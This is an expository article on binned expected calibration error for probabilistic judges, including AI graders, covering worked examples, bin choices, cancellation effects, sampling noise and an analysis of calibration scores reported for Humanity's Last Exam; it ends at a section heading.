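# Binned calibration error: its flaws, and better ways to audit probabilistic judges

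## What it means for a probabilistic judge to be calibrated

A probabilistic judge is a person or system that states a probability for a yes-or-no outcome that can later be checked. Examples are a weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain and an AI model that reads a student's answer to a mathematics problem and gives an 80 percent chance that it is correct. A single day's weather can't show whether 30 percent was a good forecast, so auditors have to look at many cases together. They usually check for calibration, which means, for example, that about 30 percent of the cases to which the judge gives 30 percent turn out to be a yes. They usually measure it with binned expected calibration error (binned ECE), which sorts the stated probabilities into ranges and averages the gap between probability and frequency across them. Binned ECE is easy to compute but has serious faults,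 and researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives. Choosing among them requires understanding what calibration is and how much it leaves out.

### The definition

Write *Y* for the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the event happens and *Y* = 0 if it does not, and *p* for the probability the judge states. The base rate is the average of *Y* over all cases, that is, the overall share in which the event happens. A judge is calibrated if

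E[*Y* | *p*] = *p*

for every value of *p* that the judge uses. The left-hand side is the average of *Y* among the cases that received probability *p*. Since *Y* is only ever 0 or 1, that average is simply the share of those cases in which the event happened. If the AI grader gives 0.8 to 100 answers, 80 of them should be correct. If only 60 are, the grader is miscalibrated at 0.8, however well it does at 0.3. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, describe a calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions people can accept at face value.

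The condition applies only to groups of cases. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with a stated probability of 0.7. On a single case, the number is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so only a 0 or a 1 can be exactly right. Over ten such cases, seven of which come out as a yes, 0.7 is perfect. The definition also does not require each day to have a "true" probability of rain. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, counted this as an advantage, because the forecasts can be checked without first finding a set of days that were identical in every relevant respect.

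A calibrated grader can give the same score to groups of answers that differ widely in how often they are correct. Suppose the grader gives 0.8 to 100 algebra answers, of which 95 are correct, and to 100 geometry answers, of which 65 are correct. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers are correct, so the grader is calibrated at 0.8, but a geometry teacher who relied on it would overestimate how many answers were correct.

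Weather forecasters studied calibration long before computer scientists did. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports probabilities and odds in some forecasts from the eighteenth century, although meteorologists used to credit W. E. Cooke with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, in 1906. The US weather service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, which gave statisticians very large sets of forecasts to check. In the same year Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, plotted stated probability against observed frequency for forecasters in Salt Lake City, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, later concluded that forecasters could assign probabilities reliably. Dawid then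 proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to be well calibrated, an awkward result because real forecasters often are not. DeGroot and Fienberg added the notion of refinement, which ranks calibrated forecasters, roughly, by how far they spread their probabilities towards 0 and 1. In machine learning, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined binned ECE, with ten bins, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made it their main metric. Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics today, with about ten new ones a year since Guo and colleagues published.

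### The probability of an event and confidence in a verdict

The 2015 and 2017 papers apply the same formula to different quantities. Naeini and colleagues (2015) binned the predicted probability of the positive outcome, as a rain forecaster would. Guo and colleagues (2017) worked with classifiers that choose one label out of many, such as the object in a photograph, and binned the classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gave that its chosen label was right.

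For a yes-or-no question, a grader's probability *p* that an answer is correct can be converted into its confidence in its verdict, which is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A grader that gives an answer a 0.2 chance of being correct will mark it wrong with confidence 0.8. The conversion discards the direction of the judgement, which can hide errors. If a grader gives 0.8 to 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 10 are correct, both probabilities are too high by 0.1. But the grader has given 200 verdicts with confidence 0.8, and 70 + 90 = 160 of them are right, which is exactly 80 percent, so an audit of confidence finds no error. Lane gives this kind of cancellation as the reason calibrating each class separately is the stricter requirement.

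Some systems report both a probability and a confidence rating, and the two need not agree. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) give probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rate their confidence in the forecast. The probabilities, averaged over seven models, broadly matched the observed frequencies. The confidence ratings helped identify which forecasts were more likely to be right. The result given the highest probability came true in 49.8 percent of the least confident group of forecasts, rising to 73.1 percent in the most confident group. The paper still does not regard the ratings as calibrated probabilities of being right, and an auditor who put them into the formula as if they were would be testing the wrong thing.

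*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's confidence in an answer it has just produced from its confidence in candidate answers it is given. Grading is the second task, and good results on the first do not automatically carry over, since a model may favour its own answers. Where human markers disagree, a model's 0.7 could mean a 70 percent chance that the verdict is right or a prediction that 70 percent of people would choose that label (*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, 2024). The formula works for confidence as well as for events, with *Y* = 1 meaning "the verdict was correct", but an auditor has to define *Y* before collecting any data.

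### Where an AI model's probability comes from

A human forecaster simply announces a number. With a language model the auditor has to choose how to get one.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), for example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answers 952 − 55 with 897 and gives its confidence as 61 percent. For AI graders, the prompts in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) request a score from 0 to 100 for the model's confidence in its own judgement. Asking works with any model and almost any task. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the replies depend on how the request is phrased, and that they don't separate whether the model represents its own uncertainty internally at all from whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately.

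The second way is to compute the confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single token, its probability can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but this tends to give longer answers lower confidence. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.9. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses another variant, in which the model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. Each digit stands for a tenth of the scale, and the confidence is the average of the midpoints of those ranges, weighted by the probability of each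 digit. If the model assigns 0.6 to the digit 8 and 0.4 to the digit 9, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

One can also ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* combines repeated sampling with stated confidence. By default, it runs each question four times, takes the majority answer, and averages the confidence the model stated in the runs that gave that answer.

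Lying between 0 and 1 does not make any of these numbers a probability of being correct. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) uses the example of a question about someone's date of birth. A model built for accuracy should give its best guess every time, even if that guess has only a 40 percent chance of being right. The model's probability of producing that answer is then close to 1, and by the same reasoning, so is the agreement among repeated samples. Both figures describe what the model will write, not whether it is true.

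Token probabilities have further problems when the judge is an AI grader. Many graders write their reasoning before their verdict, and according to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict token then only repeats a decision already made in the reasoning. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that token probabilities exceed 0.999 when the grader has to reply in a fixed data format, and that many commercial models do not reveal them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test of an AI judge on 490 pairs of answers. The judge's stated probability that the first answer would win differed from the observed win rate by 0.12 on average across bins, while the token probability differed by 0.27. This result favours asking the judge to state a probability, at least for that judge and task.

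In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small open models on four sets of questions. They held every answer and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Models of up to 72 billion parameters showed the same kind of shift. An audit therefore tests a model together with the procedure used to get a probability from it, and the result may not hold for another procedure.

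### Accuracy, ranking and overconfidence

Calibration is a much narrower property than overall quality, though people often take "well calibrated" to mean "good". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and has 70 percent accuracy (the share of its verdicts that are correct) is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Dawid had earlier made the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day, and DeGroot and Fienberg called such a forecaster "clearly useless".

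High accuracy can also make a model look well calibrated. Suppose two models report 100 percent confidence in every answer, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. Their gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.4, so the first looks far better calibrated, even though both always report the same confidence. Yang and colleagues argue from cases like this that comparing models' calibration scores partly means comparing their accuracy.

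Calibration is separate from ranking, which is the ability to give correct verdicts higher confidence than incorrect ones. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guesswork scores 0.5. Suppose two correct verdicts have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four confidences would not change AUROC, because it depends only on their order. A judge can therefore rank perfectly and be badly calibrated. In a simulation by Naeini and colleagues, one classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 and a binned ECE of 0.14. Recalibration, which adjusts the stated probabilities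 using a map fitted on labelled cases, reduced the ECE to 0.00 without changing the ranking.

A judge is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the share of its verdicts that are right, and underconfident where its confidence falls below that share. Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, unlike a small network from the 1990s. *Position* (2026) cites a growing body of work that finds language models overconfident too, sometimes more so after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. A forecaster can be overconfident even when the probability it states for an event is too low. If it says 0.1 about events that happen 30 percent of the time, it is 90 percent sure of a "no" that is right only 70 percent of the time. The same model can also be underconfident with one prompt and overconfident with another.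 In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token probabilities were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt.

### Judges A and B

Two hypothetical AI judges give the same 1,000 verdicts on students' answers, and 700 of those verdicts are correct. The outcome *Y* is whether a verdict is correct, so the base rate is 0.70. The judges differ only in their confidence. Judge A assigns 0.95 to half of the verdicts and 0.55 to the other half, while Judge B assigns 0.70 to every verdict.

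| Judge | Stated probability | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| A | 0.55 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 |

By the definition, Judge B is calibrated and Judge A is not, since A is overconfident in both groups. But a teacher with time to recheck 500 verdicts would do better with Judge A. Rechecking the verdicts A marked 0.55 would catch 250 of the 300 mistakes. With Judge B, the teacher would have no basis for choosing which verdicts to recheck, and 500 picked at random would catch about 150.

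## How binned calibration error is computed, and why the bins change the answer

Judges A and B use only three probabilities between them, so a small table can show everything about their calibration. Most judges are harder to audit. An image classifier may give 10,000 photographs 10,000 different probabilities, so that each probability has only one outcome, either 0 or 1, to compare it with. Binned ECE addresses this by pooling cases with similar probabilities.

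### The calculation

The auditor needs *N* cases, each with a stated probability *p* and a known outcome *Y*, and then follows these steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins. Guo and colleagues made them equally wide, so that ten bins would run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on.
2. Put each case into the bin that contains its *p*.
3. In each bin, compute the average stated probability and the share of cases with *Y* = 1.
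4. Take the absolute difference between those two numbers. This is the bin's gap.
5. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of all the cases.

In symbols,

binned ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*ȳ*ᵦ − *p̄*ᵦ|

where the sum runs over the bins, *n*ᵦ is the number of cases in bin *b*, *ȳ*ᵦ is the share of them with *Y* = 1, and *p̄*ᵦ is their average stated probability. Empty bins add nothing.

With ten bins, Judge A's 500 verdicts at 0.95 fall into the top bin, where 90 percent are correct, and its 500 verdicts at 0.55 fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where 50 percent are correct. In each bin, the stated probability differs from the accuracy by 0.05. Each bin holds half of the verdicts, so the binned ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05. Judge B's verdicts are all at 0.70 and 70 percent of them are correct, so its binned ECE is 0.

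The number the auditor would really like to know is the population ECE,

ECE = E[ |E[*Y* | *p*] − *p*| ]

which is the average gap over the whole distribution of cases, with a separate gap for every value of *p*. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, point out that a finite sample cannot in general provide an estimate of it, because that would take several cases with exactly the same *p*. Binning makes the calculation possible, but the result then depends on the bins.

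### Choices the formula leaves open

**Number of bins.** Naeini and colleagues used 10 bins, and Guo and colleagues used 15. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives 10 to 20 as the usual range. Using few bins groups cases that have little in common, while using many leaves so few cases in each bin that its share of correct verdicts is mostly noise.

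Equal-width bins can be very unevenly filled. Neural networks tend to be highly confident, so according to Nixon and colleagues one or two bins usually account for most of the score. Equal-mass (or "adaptive") bins are made by sorting the cases by stated probability and dividing them into groups of the same size. If a judge rarely uses some part of the scale, a bin there may have to cover a wide range of probabilities to collect enough cases.

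Ties also cause problems for equal-mass bins. Judge B gives all 1,000 verdicts the same confidence, 0.7, so their existing order in the file determines which verdicts share a bin. Suppose the file lists the 700 correct verdicts first. If we split it into ten bins of 100, seven bins are entirely correct, with a gap of 0.3, and three are entirely wrong, with a gap of 0.7. The binned ECE is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, even though the judge is perfectly calibrated. Shuffling the file would reduce the score to a few hundredths.

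**Edges.** People and language models like round numbers, and ten equal-width bins have their edges at exactly 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, put a probability that lies on an edge into the lower bin, so 0.80 joins 0.75. An auditor could just as reasonably put it into the upper bin, with 0.85. Take a judge with 100 verdicts at each of these three values, of which 85, 70 and 85 are correct:

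| Stated probability | Verdicts | Correct | Gap at this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100 | 85 | 0.10 too low |
| 0.80 | 100 | 70 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.85 | 100 | 85 | none |

If 0.80 goes into the lower bin, that bin has an average probability of 0.775 and 155 correct verdicts out of 200, which is also 0.775. The gaps in that bin and at 0.85 are both 0, so the score is 0. If 0.80 goes into the upper bin, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05 and the score is 0.067. Code that requires a probability to be strictly above the lower edge of its bin also leaves stated probabilities of exactly 0 out of the sum, because they belong to no bin. This hardly matters for an image classifier, whose confidence in its chosen label is never 0, but an AI grader may well assign a probability of 0 to an answer being correct.

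**How to combine the gaps.** Ordinary binned ECE averages the absolute gaps. The auditor can instead square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root. This root-mean-square (RMS) error gives large gaps more weight and is never smaller than the ECE. A third option is the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap in any bin. The *Calibration Error* page in the documentation for TorchMetrics, a software library, gives formulas for both RMS error and MCE.

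The three versions agree for Judge A because both gaps are 0.05, but they can differ widely. If 900 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts lie in a bin with a gap of 0.01 and the other 100 in a bin with a gap of 0.31, the binned ECE is 0.04, the RMS error is about 0.10 and the MCE is 0.31. MCE does not weight bins by size, so a single wrong verdict with a confidence of 0.9, alone in its bin, can produce an MCE of 0.9. A calibration error published without its formula is therefore hard to compare with others.

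### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binned ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before taking the gap between them, so probabilities that are too high can offset others that are too low. Nixon and colleagues give an extreme example, here called Judge C. The judge gives 450 verdicts a confidence of 0.52, all of them wrong, and another 550 a confidence of 0.58, all of them right. With ten bins, all 1,000 verdicts land between 0.5 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.553 and 55 percent are correct, so the binned ECE is 0.003.

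Taken separately, the two groups are badly miscalibrated. Confidence is 0.52 too high in one and 0.42 too low in the other, an average gap of 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465. With 15 bins, an edge at 8/15 (about 0.533) separates the groups, so the binned ECE is also 0.465.

Kumar and colleagues proved that for any set of bins, there is a distribution of cases on which the binned error is exactly 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. Their construction puts all the stated probabilities in a narrow range around one half. For example, they might be spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51, all in one bin. Every event given a probability below 0.50 happens, and no event given a higher one does. The average stated probability is 0.50 and half of the events happen, so the binned error is 0. But events given 0.495 always happen and events given 0.505 never do, so both probabilities are off by 0.505, in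 opposite directions. With narrower bins, the construction repeats this pattern inside each bin.

In the theorem, the auditor fixes the bins first, and an adversary then arranges the outcomes to fit them. The result means that a low binned ECE doesn't guarantee good calibration unless one also assumes that the true frequency changes gradually with the stated probability. Kumar and colleagues note that nobody can verify this assumption in practice. The theorem doesn't imply that typical scores are wrong by 0.49, because real judges have no reason to alternate between too high and too low in step with the auditor's bins.

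Cancellation works in only one direction. The size of an average gap cannot exceed the average size of the gaps, so over the whole distribution of cases the binned error is never more than the population error, and splitting a bin in two either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. (In a finite sample, random noise pushes the score upwards, which is a separate problem.)

Kumar and colleagues looked for the effect in VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs. They used 20,000 images to recalibrate the classifier, 5,000 to set equal-mass bins and 25,000 to measure the RMS error. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. The absolute version of the error also rose, with either type of bin. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of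 images, the absolute version gave no clear result because the margins of error were too wide. Sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, so part of the rise on ImageNet may be noise unless the estimate corrects for it.

### A tiny change that moves the score from 0 to almost one half

Binning causes cancellation, but the population ECE also has a flaw that better bins cannot fix, as Błasiok and colleagues show with a very small example.

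Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. A judge that gives every case a probability of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, since half of the outcomes are 1, and its ECE is 0. Now suppose the judge improves very slightly, giving 1/2 − ε when the outcome is 0 and 1/2 + ε when it is 1, for some tiny ε > 0. The outcome is never 1 when the judge gives 1/2 − ε, so the gap there is 1/2 − ε. It is always 1 when the judge gives 1/2 + ε, so the gap there is 1 − (1/2 + ε), which is also 1/2 − ε. The population ECE has jumped from 0 to almost 1/2, however small ε is.

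Binned ECE can fall on either side of the jump, depending on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins has an edge at exactly 1/2, which separates the two kinds of case and gives a score of 1/2 − ε. An odd number has a bin centred on 1/2, and if ε is small enough, both kinds of case fall into that bin and their errors cancel, giving a score of 0. With ε = 0.01, the judge (Judge D from here on) scores 0.49 with the ten bins used by Naeini and colleagues and 0 with the 15 used by Guo and colleagues.

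It is unclear which score describes Judge D better. By the definition of calibration, 0.49 is correct, because events given 0.51 always happen. Yet Judge D would become perfectly calibrated if it moved each probability by 0.01. It is also more useful than the judge that always says 1/2, since anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every outcome. An auditor who relied on the population ECE would rate Judge D worse than that judge, even though its probabilities are slightly closer to the outcomes. Several later measures of calibration avoid this jump by changing only gradually as the probabilities change.

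Researchers disagree about how often real judges come near such a jump. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly when one can occur. If there are finitely many distinct cases, at least two of them must have the same stated probability but different true frequencies. Judges that meet this condition are vanishingly rare among all possible judges. (With a continuous range of cases, a jump can occur even if no single probability accounts for a measurable share of them.) The paper also compares binned ECE with a version that removes the jumps by adding random noise to a classifier's raw scores. The two gave nearly identical results across various models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that noise in the data and in training keeps real models away from the jumps.

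That is reassuring for image classifiers, which compute their confidence to many decimal places and seldom repeat a value. It is less reassuring for a language model that states a confidence of 0.8 for hundreds of different answers, because the jump requires shared values. Judge B also gives many verdicts the same confidence. If it raised its confidence to 0.701 on the 700 correct verdicts and lowered it to 0.699 on the 300 wrong ones, its population ECE would go from 0 to 0.419.

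### Rankings that depend on the bins

People often use binned ECE to decide which of several models is best calibrated. The four judges show how badly that can go:

| Judge | Binned ECE, 10 bins | Binned ECE, 15 bins |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.95 and 0.55, both 0.05 too high) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B (always 0.70, calibrated) | 0 | 0 |
| C (0.52 always wrong, 0.58 always right) | 0.003 | 0.465 |
| D (0.49 never happens, 0.51 always happens) | 0.49 | 0 |

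With ten bins, Judge C looks much better calibrated than Judge A, and Judge D looks much worse. With 15 bins, both comparisons reverse. Judge A's score stays the same because its errors all have the same sign and so cannot cancel.

Real models show the same instability as these artificial judges. Nixon and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and made several versions of it, each recalibrated by a different method. They ranked the versions with a range of calibration measures, computing each with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and checked whether the order stayed the same. They summarised the agreement as a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was only 0.37 for equal-width bins and 0.59 for equal-mass bins, so they recommend equal-mass bins.

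The type of bin mattered as well as the number. Another of their comparisons covered eight recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made popular and which divides a model's raw scores by a single fitted number. Temperature scaling ranked first under the standard equal-width ECE, but fifth under a version that differed only in using equal-mass bins.

These results show that small differences in binned ECE, the kind on which papers often base a claim of improvement, may be a product of the bins. They do not show that changing the bins would make a grossly overconfident model look well calibrated, because recalibrated versions of one network may all be fairly well calibrated, and close scores are easy to reorder. Błasiok and colleagues also cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which compared image classifiers on ImageNet, and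 say that in both studies a different number of bins could change which of two models appeared better calibrated. A sensible precaution is to compute the score with several numbers of bins and to distrust any ranking that changes.

### Judges that use only a few values

Much of this trouble disappears when a judge uses only a few distinct probabilities. The auditor can then group the cases by value, so that every value has its own bin. Kumar and colleagues write the squared error of such a judge as

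Σ (share of cases at *s*) × (*s* − *ȳ*ₛ)²

where the sum runs over the distinct values *s*, and *ȳ*ₛ is the share of cases at *s* that turned out to be a yes. Replacing the square with an absolute value gives the ordinary ECE. There are no edges to place, and errors at different values cannot cancel. Judge A scores 0.05 and Judge C scores 0.465, with nothing for the auditor to choose.

Many AI judges are close to this case. A grader that replies with a digit from 0 to 9 has ten possible values, and one that replies on a scale from 0 to 100 may in practice use only six or seven. But the method needs many cases at each value. If only three verdicts have a confidence of 0.62, the share that is correct can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the auditor has to collect more verdicts or pool some values.

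A judge with continuous output can be modified to state only a finite set of probabilities, which makes its calibration error measurable. Kumar and colleagues first fit a smooth recalibration curve, then sort its outputs into equal-mass bins and replace each output with the average for its bin. The binning loses some detail, which can raise the mean squared error of the judge's probabilities.

Grouping by value doesn't remove the jump in the population ECE. Judge D outputs only two values and has an ECE of 0.49. If it rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would output 0.5 every time and have an ECE of 0.

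### The calibration error in *Humanity's Last Exam*

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a well-known AI benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, and it reports each model's calibration error next to its accuracy. The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 percent. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the correct one and records the stated confidence. Its instructions are to enter 100 if the reply contains no confidence, so a wrong answer without a stated confidence gets the largest possible error.

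The score is the RMS version, computed with code from an earlier paper by Hendrycks and colleagues on image classifiers. The bins are equal-mass, and the user sets the number of cases in each bin rather than the number of bins. *AugMix* (2019), another paper on image classifiers, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin. *AssertBench* (2025), a test of whether language models stand by their own assertions, describes the same procedure with bins of 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests AI-written proofs in theoretical computer science, follows *Humanity's Last Exam* and sets the bin size to 40 for its 398 problems. These benchmarks use the same formula but group predictions at different levels of detail, and none of their scores is directly comparable with an ordinary binned ECE.

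For the models of early 2025, the bins made little difference. Phan and colleagues found accuracies between 2.7 and 13.4 percent and calibration errors between 73 and 89 percent. Models this overconfident have large gaps of the same sign in nearly every bin, so very little cancels, and the score is close to average confidence minus accuracy. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports average confidence and accuracy for four OpenAI models, along with a baseline that replaces each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. The table adds two columns calculated from these results, one for average confidence minus accuracy and one for the error that random confidence should produce if the bins cover every answer. All figures are percentages.

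| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference | Published error | Published error, random confidence | Expected error, random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 35 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 59 | 57 | 39 | 43 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 83 | 80 | 42 | 47 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 85 | 83 | 45 | 51 |

Three of the four models did much worse than random confidence would have, and o3 did about as well as random confidence. Han and colleagues found no strong relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Its calibration error was lower than the other models' because it spread its confidence over the whole scale. They also point out that on an exam where most answers are wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

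The published errors are also slightly too small. If the bins cover every answer, the RMS error cannot be less than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, yet the published errors for o4-mini, o3-mini and o1 are smaller than this by more than rounding can explain. The random baselines are too low as well. Random confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so accuracy should be about the same in every bin, and with accuracy *a* the error should be close to √(1/12 + (0.5 − *a*)²). For o1 that is 51 percent, against a published 45. A likely explanation is that the calculation skips the last bin, which holds the most confident answers. Leaving out the top 5 to 7 percent of answers, which would be one or two bins of 100 answers, while still dividing by the full number reproduces all four baselines. The omission changes the models' own scores by only two or three points,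 and the models remain badly overconfident. It would matter more in a smaller test, since a single bin of 40 is a tenth of 398 cases.

The way Phan and colleagues chose the questions also raised the calibration errors. They accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried it on got it wrong, and those models included o1 and three others that they later tested. This filter removes many questions on which a model's high confidence was justified, so even a model calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on this exam.

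*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error does not show whether a model makes things up, contrary to Phan and colleagues, who interpret a high error as a sign that it does. A model that invents every answer and states 0 percent confidence each time has a calibration error of 0, while one that is always right but states 0 percent confidence each time has an error of 100 percent.

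Models have become far more accurate on the exam since then, so the choice of bins matters more. As accuracy approaches average confidence, some answers will be underconfident and others overconfident, and how much these errors cancel will depend on which answers share a bin. If a model gives 600 answers a confidence of exactly 95 percent, bins of 100 must split them arbitrarily, as happened with Judge B. Grouping the answers by stated confidence would avoid this.

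## Sampling error: why a perfectly calibrated judge still gets a positive score

Judge B gives every verdict a confidence of 0.70, and in the long run it is right 70 percent of the time. If an auditor checks ten new verdicts, the gap between confidence and accuracy will be 0 only if exactly seven are correct, which happens about 27 percent of the time. On average, the absolute gap is 0.11. A calibrated judge usually gets a positive binned ECE from a small sample, so an auditor needs to know how large a score chance alone can produce.

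### How much noise to expect

Chance errors often cancel in an average, but not in binned ECE, because it takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging. If luck makes a judge look 0.1 too confident in one bin and 0.1 too cautious in another, the signed gaps average 0, but the binned ECE is 0.1.

To calculate the size of the effect, suppose a calibrated judge gives probabilities that are all close to *p* for *N* labelled cases, which are split into *B* equal-mass bins of *N*/*B* cases each.

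1. A single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The share of yes outcomes in a bin is an average of *N*/*B* of them, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*B*/*N*.
2. The judge is calibrated, so the signed gap in each bin is 0 on average. It roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)*B*/*N*).
3. The absolute value of such a variable averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.
4. All the bins have the same expected gap and their weights sum to 1, so this is also the expected score:

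expected binned ECE ≈ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*)*B* / (π*N*) )

The approximation is accurate even in tiny bins. For Judge B's ten verdicts in one bin, it gives 0.116, and the exact value is 0.112. The table shows the expected score of a perfectly calibrated judge when *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.2, meaning *p* is about 0.28 or 0.72.

| Labels | 4 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.15 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
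| 350 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

Some audits of AI judges use only a few hundred labels, or even a few dozen, so a published score of 0.06 may not be evidence of miscalibration. Halving the noise requires four times as many labels or a quarter as many bins.

The noise also differs between judges. With 350 labels and ten bins, a calibrated judge whose probabilities are all near 0.95 has an expected score of 0.03, half that of a calibrated judge whose probabilities are all near 0.72. The score is lower because outcomes vary less when the probability is near 0.95. Ranking the two by binned ECE would therefore favour the more confident judge, even though both are calibrated.

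The root-mean-square version has the same problem. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) derive its exact expected square for a calibrated judge whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With *B* equal-width bins and *N* labels, it is (*B*/6*N*) × (1 − (1 − 1/*B*)^*N*). For ten bins and 350 labels, that is 0.0048, or an RMS error of about 0.07.

### The opposite error from wide bins

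By the formula, using fewer bins lowers the calibrated judge's expected score, which falls to 0.02 when all 350 labels are in a single bin. But wide bins also let real errors of opposite sign cancel, so the score may understate how miscalibrated a judge is.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both errors into one bound. They assume that the true frequency changes at most *L* times as fast as the stated probability (for a calibrated judge, *L* = 1). With equal-width bins, the expected distance between the binned ECE and the population ECE is then at most

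(1 + *L*)/*B* + √( 2*B* ln 2 / *N* )

The first term accounts for cancellation and shrinks as the number of bins, *B*, grows, while the second accounts for noise and increases. Their sum is smallest when *B* grows in proportion to the cube root of *N*. The bound then shrinks in proportion to 1 over the cube root of *N*, so halving it takes eight times as many labels. The same rates hold for equal-mass bins. Futami and Fujisawa used the cube root of *N* as the number of bins in their experiments, which gives 7 bins for 350 cases, 10 for 1,000 and 21 for 10,000.

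The cube root is a reasonable default, but the theorem gives only the rate at which the number of bins should grow. The best number also depends on *L*, which the auditor does not know. With *L* = 1 and 1,000 labels, the bound is lowest at about 23 bins, where it is 0.27. That is far too loose to show whether a score of 0.05 is mostly noise.

Noise raises the score and cancellation lowers it, so the expected binned ECE can be higher or lower than the population ECE, as Futami and Fujisawa point out.

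### Measuring the bias by simulation

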